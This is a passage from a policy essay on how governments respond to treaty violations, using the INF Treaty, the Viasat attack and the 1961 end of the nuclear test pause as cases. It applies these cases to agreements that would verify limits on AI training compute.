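Finding a violation achieves little unless it leads to something. The INF Treaty went through nearly every possible response after the United States concluded that Russia had tested a banned missile:

| Date | American response |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Raises the matter privately with Russia |
| July 2014 | Accuses Russia in public |
| Late 2017 | Names the missile and restricts exports to two Russian companies |
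| February 2019 | Suspends its own obligations, and Russia does the same |
| August 2019 | Leaves the treaty, and tests a missile of its own 16 days later |

Russia denied the violation throughout and kept the missile. The responses failed to restore compliance, but they eventually freed the United States from a limit it believed Russia was ignoring.

Consultation is the sensible first step because some apparent breaches are accidents or misreadings. It needs a channel that people already use, a point *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) makes about the planned incident line between Washington and Beijing. But private talks also let a violator stall, as the first entry in the table suggests.

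A government that publicly exposes another state's conduct gives up some secrecy, since convincing evidence often reveals how it was obtained. Exposure works best on a state that wants something from its accusers. The Soviet Union gave up the Krasnoyarsk radar when it wanted further arms agreements, whereas Russia in May 2022 had little reputation left to lose in the countries that accused it of the Viasat cyberattack.

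Sanctions can target individual officers and companies, but they tend to come late. The EU first imposed sanctions for cyberattacks in July 2020, partly in response to NotPetya, which had happened three years earlier. Sanctions also have less effect on a country already under sanctions for something else.

Reciprocal suspension means that when one party breaks an agreement, the injured party stops meeting its own obligations. It suits weapons limits, where each side accepts restraint in exchange for the other's. It is a bad response to an attack on a hospital, since hacking the attacker's hospitals would only harm more civilians. A government could instead suspend data exchanges or market access, for example.

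A violator that has prepared in secret also gets a head start. The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it was ending a three-year pause in nuclear testing, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September, after three Soviet explosions, but the United States did not resume atmospheric tests until the following April. Before the 1963 treaty took effect, American agencies were already preparing larger underground tests and new testing techniques.

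During a delay like this, an AI developer could train a model and copy it. Governments took 75 days to blame Russia for the Viasat attack. In that time, by the earlier estimate of its capacity, the Horinger data centre could perform about 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the threshold in California's law. Daley therefore wants monitoring during training, a fast procedure for challenges, and consequences agreed beforehand, starting with closer inspection and escalating to loss of market access. The parties would also have to agree on who decides whether a breach has happened, because a violator with a veto could delay the response until the training run was over.
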